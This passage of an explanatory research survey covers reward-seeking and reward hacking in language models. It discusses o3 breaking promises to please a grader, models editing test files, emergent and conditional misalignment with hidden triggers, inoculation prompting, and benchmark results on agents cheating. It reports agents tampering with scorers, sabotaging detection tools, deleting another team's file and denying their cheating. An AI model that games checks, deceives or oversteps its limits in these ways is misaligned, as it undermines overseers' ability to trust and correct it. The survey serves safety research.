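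One transcript shows the conflict in the model's reasoning. A late copy recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a serious failure, and considered admitting that it couldn't finish. It then reasoned about whether the grader would pass that answer, decided that the unit tests would fail, and went ahead with the false promise. The researchers chose this transcript as an illustration, so we can't use it to estimate how often the model reasoned this way.

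### Models that had learned to cheat

The researchers also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, one based on gpt-oss-120b and the other on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Redwood had rewarded them for passing unit tests, and both learned to edit the test files.

On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The larger rise in gpt-oss-120b fits Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training more deeply and reasoned more openly about reward. Documents about OpenAI's graders may also have been less relevant to Kimi, which isn't an OpenAI model.

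This is some of the best evidence that rewarding a specific cheat can produce something broader than a habit. If a model had learned only to edit test files, whether a grader likes list comprehensions should not affect its code. Redwood's training had never rewarded the choice to use them, and the documents didn't mention test files. The selection explanation is supported by what we know the training rewarded, and the goal attribution by a separate experiment showing that the resulting model responds more to graders' preferences.

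### What else could widen the gap

Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations for the growing gap in o3. One is that later checkpoints reason at greater length, which gives them more chances to remember the documents, but the gap also grew among runs with reasoning of similar length. Another is that later checkpoints find it less believable that OpenAI's leadership has views on quotation marks. When asked to rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave every party's documents slightly lower ratings and showed no sign of trusting the grader's more than before.

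A harder problem is that the models may not recall both preferences while they work. When asked directly, the o3 checkpoints could usually recall what both the user and the grader preferred. But in four of the coding evaluations, when their reasoning mentioned anything from the documents, it was almost always the grader's preference. A model that remembers only that the grader likes comprehensions could infer that the user likes them too, just as it could if it had been given only that one belief. Its use of comprehensions then wouldn't show whether it wanted to satisfy the grader or serve the user.

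To check whether memory explained the trend, the researchers looked only at runs in which the model correctly recalled at least one party's preference and didn't mix any up. The gap still grew, with at least 99.7% probability for each comparison with the grader. But this filter also keeps runs in which the model remembered only the grader's preference, so belief transfer remains possible. It kept very few runs from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1% on any of the ten evaluations the researchers added to their original four. Keeping only runs in which the model recalled both preferences would be a better check, if there are enough of them.

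Selective memory may itself be a sign of what a model is after. Each of the three models with known aims was best at recalling the preferences of the party it had learned to please. If o3 remembers the grader because it cares about the grader, then its selective memory is part of reward-seeking, not an alternative explanation. O3 may also remember the grader because coding tasks bring graders to mind more readily than company leaders. The researchers suggest testing the grader against Python's official style guide, which is even more closely related to code, but they haven't run that experiment.

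The finetuning can also change more than a model's beliefs. In a separate evaluation, the three models with known aims acted for their chosen party about 70% of the time before finetuning and between 37% and 46% of the time afterward, though each still favored its own party over the others. The gpt-oss-120b reward hacker had learned to edit test files, but after finetuning it did so only 2% of the time, no more than the unmodified model. It still passed impossible tests more often than the unmodified model, 39% of the time compared with 16%, by writing special cases into its code. These side effects seem more likely to have weakened the dispositions the researchers wanted to measure than to have created them.

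The evidence about how reward-seeking grows comes from one training run of one family of models, and mostly from short programming tasks. An agent that works for days on a research project may behave differently. The researchers also needed many attempts to find documents and training settings that worked, so if another model showed no gap, they couldn't easily tell whether it wasn't seeking reward or the finetuning had failed. Future models may also learn to recognize implanted beliefs. A search of the models' reasoning in about 80,000 runs found one run in which the model suspected that its information about the grader might be false, but a model could have doubts without writing them down.

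### Approval for its own sake, or for something else

A large gap doesn't show why the grader's opinion matters to a model. *11 Open Empirical Problems in Reward-Seeking* acknowledges that the results fit both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it to reach some other goal.

It proposes to separate the two by changing a different belief, about whether graders have any power over the model's long-term goals. For example, one copy of a model could learn that its scores decide whether OpenAI deploys it, while another learns that nobody will use the scores for anything. Both copies would still believe that the grader prefers comprehensions. A model that wants approval for its own sake should follow that preference in both cases, while a model that wants to be deployed should stop following it when the scores have no consequences.

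Even this would need care, because a model that seeks only high reward during training might also stop pursuing scores that nobody uses if it concluded that they aren't rewards. The documents would have to make clear that the scores still change the model's parameters but not its chances of being deployed. That belief may be hard to implant, since changing a model's parameters can affect those chances.

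### Does the result meet Turner's test?

To meet Turner's standard, a model must reliably give up its task to get reward. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time, above his threshold of 70%, but this doesn't meet the standard because the grader rewarded completion. The model gave up honesty, but it could finish the task and still get the reward. The experiments on coding style don't meet the standard either, because the code works whichever style the model chooses.

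The opposite condition comes closer. There the model believed that the grader rewarded honesty and OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. In 91% of runs it didn't break its promise, even though that left the task unfinished. But a model might keep a promise because it values honesty, and reading about honesty seems to have encouraged this anyway. The early checkpoint, which was much less sensitive to the grader, also didn't break its promise in 76% of runs.

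A cleaner test would need a grader that rewards something with no value of its own, such as an empty file, when the user wants a working program. The example where o3 answered 4 when asked for an odd number has this form, but one hand-picked answer can't show that a model does this reliably or across different kinds of tasks.

The o3 checkpoints meet Turner's requirement that the behavior come from standard training, since the documents added only beliefs about what various parties like. But Turner also requires that a model try to influence the reward signal itself, and Højmark and colleagues measured coding style, broken promises and falsified reports, not attempts to tamper with reward, so their results don't refute his prediction. However, by late in training, how often o3 broke its promise depended on what it had read about the grader, whereas a model with only a fixed habit of finishing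 tasks would have broken it about equally often regardless.

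## Does the failure come back in new settings?

Once developers find that a model cheats, they need to know where else it will misbehave. A simple selection explanation predicts that the model will repeat the behavior training rewarded when it is in similar situations, and will show little other misbehavior. A reward-seeking explanation predicts that the model will cheat wherever it believes its grader rewards cheating. Since late 2025, several experiments have produced results that fit neither prediction.

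### From cheating on code to sabotage

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning, and its misbehavior spread to sabotage and deception in other settings. They then gave it ordinary safety training on chat-like prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), this training reduced misbehavior in chat-like tests to zero, but up to 70% of the original effect remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent.

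The rewards for cheating on code explain why the model cheats on code, but not why it sabotages a tool for catching cheats. A wish for reward explains a little more, since a reward-seeker might sabotage the tool if it expected to get more reward as a result. But it would have no reason to misbehave when misbehaving brought no reward.

Misbehavior can also spread when training involves no reward. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to imitate examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without warning them. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. No grader scored the model's attempts, so the training gave it no reward to pursue. A habit of writing insecure code would not explain why it praised Nazis either.

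MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that telling the model during training that hacking was allowed reduced its misbehavior in other settings by 75% to 90%, even though cheating still earned reward. A developer who knew only which actions the training rewarded could not have predicted whether the model told this or the one not told would be more dangerous elsewhere.

### Asking for the unwanted behavior

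*Inoculation prompting* means telling a model during training that the unwanted behavior is allowed, or even asking for it. Two papers introduced it in October 2025. One of them, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), trained a small open-weight model, Qwen-2-7B, on programming problems. Every example answer hard-coded the result of the one visible test. In the inoculated version, the prompt asked for code that passed that test and failed on other inputs.

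When the researchers removed the request, the inoculated model hard-coded less and solved more problems than a model trained on the same answers with ordinary prompts. With two of the four requests, it also solved more problems than it had before training, probably because the cheating examples still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code. In the paper's results, hacking decreased but did not disappear, so Anthropic's summary that the model "does not learn to hack" is too strong.

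The hard-coding policy from the earlier worked example shows one way this could happen. Suppose the policy hard-codes 10% of the time and we train it to imitate hard-coded answers. Each step raises its logit by

step size × (1 − p)

where p is the current probability of hard-coding. With a step size of 1, five steps raise p from 0.10 to 0.72. Now suppose we add an instruction that by itself raises p to 0.90, and that this effect of the instruction stays fixed. The policy already behaves much like the examples, so five steps raise its underlying logit by only about 0.43. Without the instruction, p is then about 0.15. With it, p is about 0.93.

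Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, suggest a similar mechanism, in which a prompt that makes the trait less surprising reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. Requests that drew out more of the unwanted behavior before training tended to work better as inoculations, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four comparisons. But none of their requests made Qwen-2-7B hack before training, and inoculation still worked on it, so this mechanism can't be the whole explanation.

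The method is also sensitive to wording. In another experiment, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on math problems where the user's proposed answer was always right, which taught it to agree with users. Asking the model during training to "behave as if" the answer were correct reduced this sycophancy much more than asking it to "respond as if" it were correct.

Tan and colleagues inoculated models against broader misbehavior by training them on insecure code or examples of reward hacking with a prompt that said "You are a malicious, evil assistant". When tested without the prompt, these models showed much less of the broad misbehavior than models trained without inoculation, but they still wrote insecure code or hacked as the examples had taught them. Training can therefore produce the narrow habit without much of the broad misbehavior, even though the same examples can produce both.

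### Misbehavior behind a trigger

In the calculation, the inoculated policy hard-codes 93% of the time if the instruction returns. Dubiński and colleagues found that real models can behave similarly, and that other prompts can also bring the misbehavior back.

One of their experiments mixed answers modeled on Hitler's biography with many more ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the trained model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same unusual formatting as the training examples. The researchers then trained models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, this almost eliminated the behavior in tests without the prompt. When the test included the prompt, the models called themselves Hitler nearly every time. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the behavior back at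 substantial rates.

Diluting bad examples with good ones can also hide misbehavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip.

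They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat in the training data. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in standard tests. Asking it to format its answer as a Python string raised this to 25%. Training on helpful chat afterward worked better than mixing. After 10,000 such examples, the rate with the Python prompt was 0.41%, though still about ten times the rate without it.

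Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. A habit explanation correctly predicts that cues from training will matter, but it doesn't predict that mentioning a fishing trip will lead the model to give bad advice unrelated to recipes. Reward-seeking predicts even less, because a mention of the sea gives the model no information about a grader.

All of these experiments trained models by imitation, and reinforcement learning may leave weaker triggers. Training GPT-4.1 on its own answers, which is closer to reinforcement learning, reduced the rate of misaligned answers under the exact inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. Including written reasoning in the training examples also helped in another model. But MacDiarmid and colleagues tested for misbehavior without their inoculation prompt, so we can't tell from their 75% to 90% reduction what would happen if a user wrote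 a similar prompt.

### More hacking from honest answers

Hacking can also increase when training reinforces only honest work. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding tasks with a prompt that encouraged it to hack the tests. They drew ten attempts at each task and discarded every hack, which left 146 honest solutions. Then they removed the prompt and trained the model on those solutions, including the reasoning. The model hacked more afterward, even on tasks of the same kind.

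Training could have strengthened the reasoning in the training examples along with the honest answers, and on other tasks the same reasoning could lead to a hack. In half of the examples, the reasoning mentioned a test case, and in 32% it stated an intention to pass the tests, even though the final code was honest. This explains the hacking better than the two alternatives. If training only strengthened the final behavior it rewarded, hacking should have fallen. It should also have fallen if the model was learning what graders want, because the model should have learned that they want honest solutions.

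Turner sees the result as a success for the idea that reward reinforces the computations that led to an action, though he acknowledged in 2022 that this isn't true in general. A commenter proposed training on the final code alone, which would help show whether the reasoning was responsible, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable.

The effect also depended on the starting model. Azarbal and colleagues trained several other models on the same honest solutions. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. In every model, though, removing the encouraging prompt before training led to more hacking than keeping it.

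This makes it harder to infer a model's training history from its behavior. If developers audited this training for rewarded hacks, they would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the hacking came from somewhere else. In later work, Azarbal and colleagues reversed the method. They generated answers with prompts that discouraged misbehavior, then trained on those answers with prompts that were more tolerant of it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this teaches models to resist misbehavior even when their instructions permit it.

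### Does training change the model's character?

Many of these results make more sense if training changes what kind of character the model writes as. A pretrained language model has learned to continue text by many sorts of people, and later training makes it write mostly as a helpful assistant. When that assistant secretly gives users insecure code, the text fits a malicious character better than a helpful one. If training moves the model toward such a character, it may also do other things that character would do.

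MacDiarmid and colleagues explain inoculation in a similar way. They propose that pretraining links reward hacking with other misbehavior, and that permission to hack breaks the link. An assistant that hacks because someone asked it to can still be a good assistant. Unlike a list of rewarded actions, this proposal can explain why changing the prompt could prevent sabotage.

The character account also covers behavior that isn't a hack. Tan and colleagues trained a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. It became somewhat misaligned in unrelated conversations, while a model trained to express popular tastes did not. Adding the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt during training reduced the effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model had somehow inferred malign intent from the odd answers. That would explain why the prompt helped, but they have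 no separate evidence for it.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on text that discussed Claude's supposed tendency to hack but contained no examples of hacking. Hacking increased or decreased depending on the documents. These preliminary results are consistent with models acting according to what they have read about themselves. Work cited by Dubiński and colleagues found that models with emergent misalignment also rate themselves as more harmful, and that these ratings fall again after corrective training. This is weaker evidence, because training that makes a model say alarming things in general could also make it say them about itself.

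Better behavior can also spread beyond the cases used in training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehavior to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits.

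A change in character explains why a model would act well when it faces a dilemma of its own, which a habit of giving good advice doesn't explain by itself. The direct training looks more like a narrow habit, or like learning what one particular test rewards. The audits matter because the test scores improved under both methods.

The character account is too easy to fit to results after the fact. Few people would have predicted that a liking for bad recorder music makes an assistant malicious. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas", different characters for different cues. But if we can suppose a new character for every prompt, the account is compatible with any behavior. To test it, researchers would need to describe the character before seeing the results, then predict which new situations will bring it out and what the model will do there.

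The account also doesn't exclude reward-seeking, since the character a model takes on could be the reward-seeking AI it has read about. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which alignment training carried over to new settings significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders during training. Reward-seeking predicts this, because a model that attributes the training to a particular grader may learn only what that grader wants and behave differently elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues call this support preliminary. Artificial-looking training examples might also make a model more aware of graders, and such examples may carry over badly for other reasons.

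### Are the newest models cheating less?

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reported for TechRadar in December that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The figures come from Gray Swan, an AI security startup. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to finish a task. In one case, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

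InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures compare current models with their rivals, so they don't show whether the OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat less than their predecessors did.

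Some separate evidence suggests that newer models misbehave less. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. *CheatBench*, a benchmark by Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), reports a larger drop. Across the same nine kinds of task, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 48.8% of cases on average and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 11%.

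Other comparisons show no steady decline. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published tests of five models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The last two differ by six runs out of 475, which could easily be chance. Phan and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less than several 2026 models on matched tasks. The older models found fewer of the planted opportunities, but they also took fewer of those they found, so a lack of skill doesn't fully explain their lower rates.

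CheatBench doesn't explicitly forbid every form of cheating. In one task, an agent writes a story for an interviewer who is judging its ability, and a log file mentions where another candidate's story is stored. Reading the log is allowed, but opening the other story counts as cheating. The percentages below, from Phan and colleagues, show how much cheating rates depend on the kind of task.

| Model | Software engineering | Creative writing | Mathematical research | Menial computation | All ten categories |
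|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 35 | 90 | 100 | 47 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 | 100 | 98 | 100 | 75 |

GPT-6 Sol scored zero for cheating on software engineering tasks, so someone who tested it only on those would miss its cheating elsewhere. Developers may have focused on removing cheating from programming tasks, but the table isn't evidence of a recent fix, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored zero on them.

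The software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much as the task. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases on average with its developer's own software and in 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative. GPT-6 Astra's average barely changed, from 51.7% to 49.2%. A low cheating rate for a model like Muse Spark may rise when a customer connects it to different software.

GPT-6 Astra's 47% on CheatBench is also hard to compare with GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% in Gray Swan's test. CheatBench seems to produce higher rates, since Gemini 3.8 Flash, Grok 4.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 all cheated more often on it than in Gray Swan's test. But those differences are much smaller than the one between the two Astra results. GPT-6.2 Astra may really cheat less, or Gray Swan's scenarios may be closer to what OpenAI trained it on.

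### A disposition removed, or a grader better anticipated

If cheating did fall between two versions of a model, one explanation is that the developers removed the disposition to cheat. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to grading during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has renewed its efforts to fix or remove environments that reward misbehavior, though it says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* gives good reason to expect such repairs to help. It describes four kinds of flawed environment, and models learned to exploit the flaw in all four during ordinary reinforcement learning. AISI also thinks that how much a model cheats depends heavily on training techniques, not only on its capability.

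On the other reading, the model has become better at working out what graders check. It behaves well in tests because it expects that to score well, and it might still cheat where it expected cheating to score better. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* doubts that OpenAI could have corrected serious reward hacking between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which came out less than two months apart. The short gap is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence about how Astra behaves, and OpenAI may have had a new technique ready. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suspects that some of Astra's apparently better behavior is a warning sign. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what the results show.

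One CheatBench result seems to count against this second reading. Agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty did not cheat less than other agents. If they behaved well only to satisfy a grader, we might expect them to cheat less when they suspected a test. But finding a planted clue gives an agent both more reason to be suspicious and more opportunity to cheat, which could hide the effect. A model can also suspect a test without saying so.

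A better test would change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3. Testing the late checkpoint only when it believed its grader rewarded honesty could have suggested that training had removed most of its dishonesty, but the model usually broke its promise when it believed the opposite.

Researchers could make the same comparison for a new model that rarely cheats. They would teach one copy that graders reward honest reports of failure and another that graders reward finishing by any means. Both copies would also learn that users want honesty. If the first copy cheats 1% of the time and the second 2%, the disposition is probably gone, at least in that setting. If the second cheats 60% of the time, the model rarely cheated in ordinary tests because it anticipated what the grader would reward. Repeating the experiment on the previous version would show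 whether training had made the model less sensitive to what graders reward or had only changed what it expected them to reward.

The two copies could also both behave well because the habit survives but appears only when a cue is present, as in the fish experiment. Researchers could check for this by giving the model new tasks that resemble the training environments that rewarded cheating. If the habit survives, the model should cheat on these tasks whatever it believes about its grader. Dubiński and colleagues point out that testers are unlikely to guess the right cues without knowing the training data, so outsiders would need developers to tell them which environments rewarded cheating.
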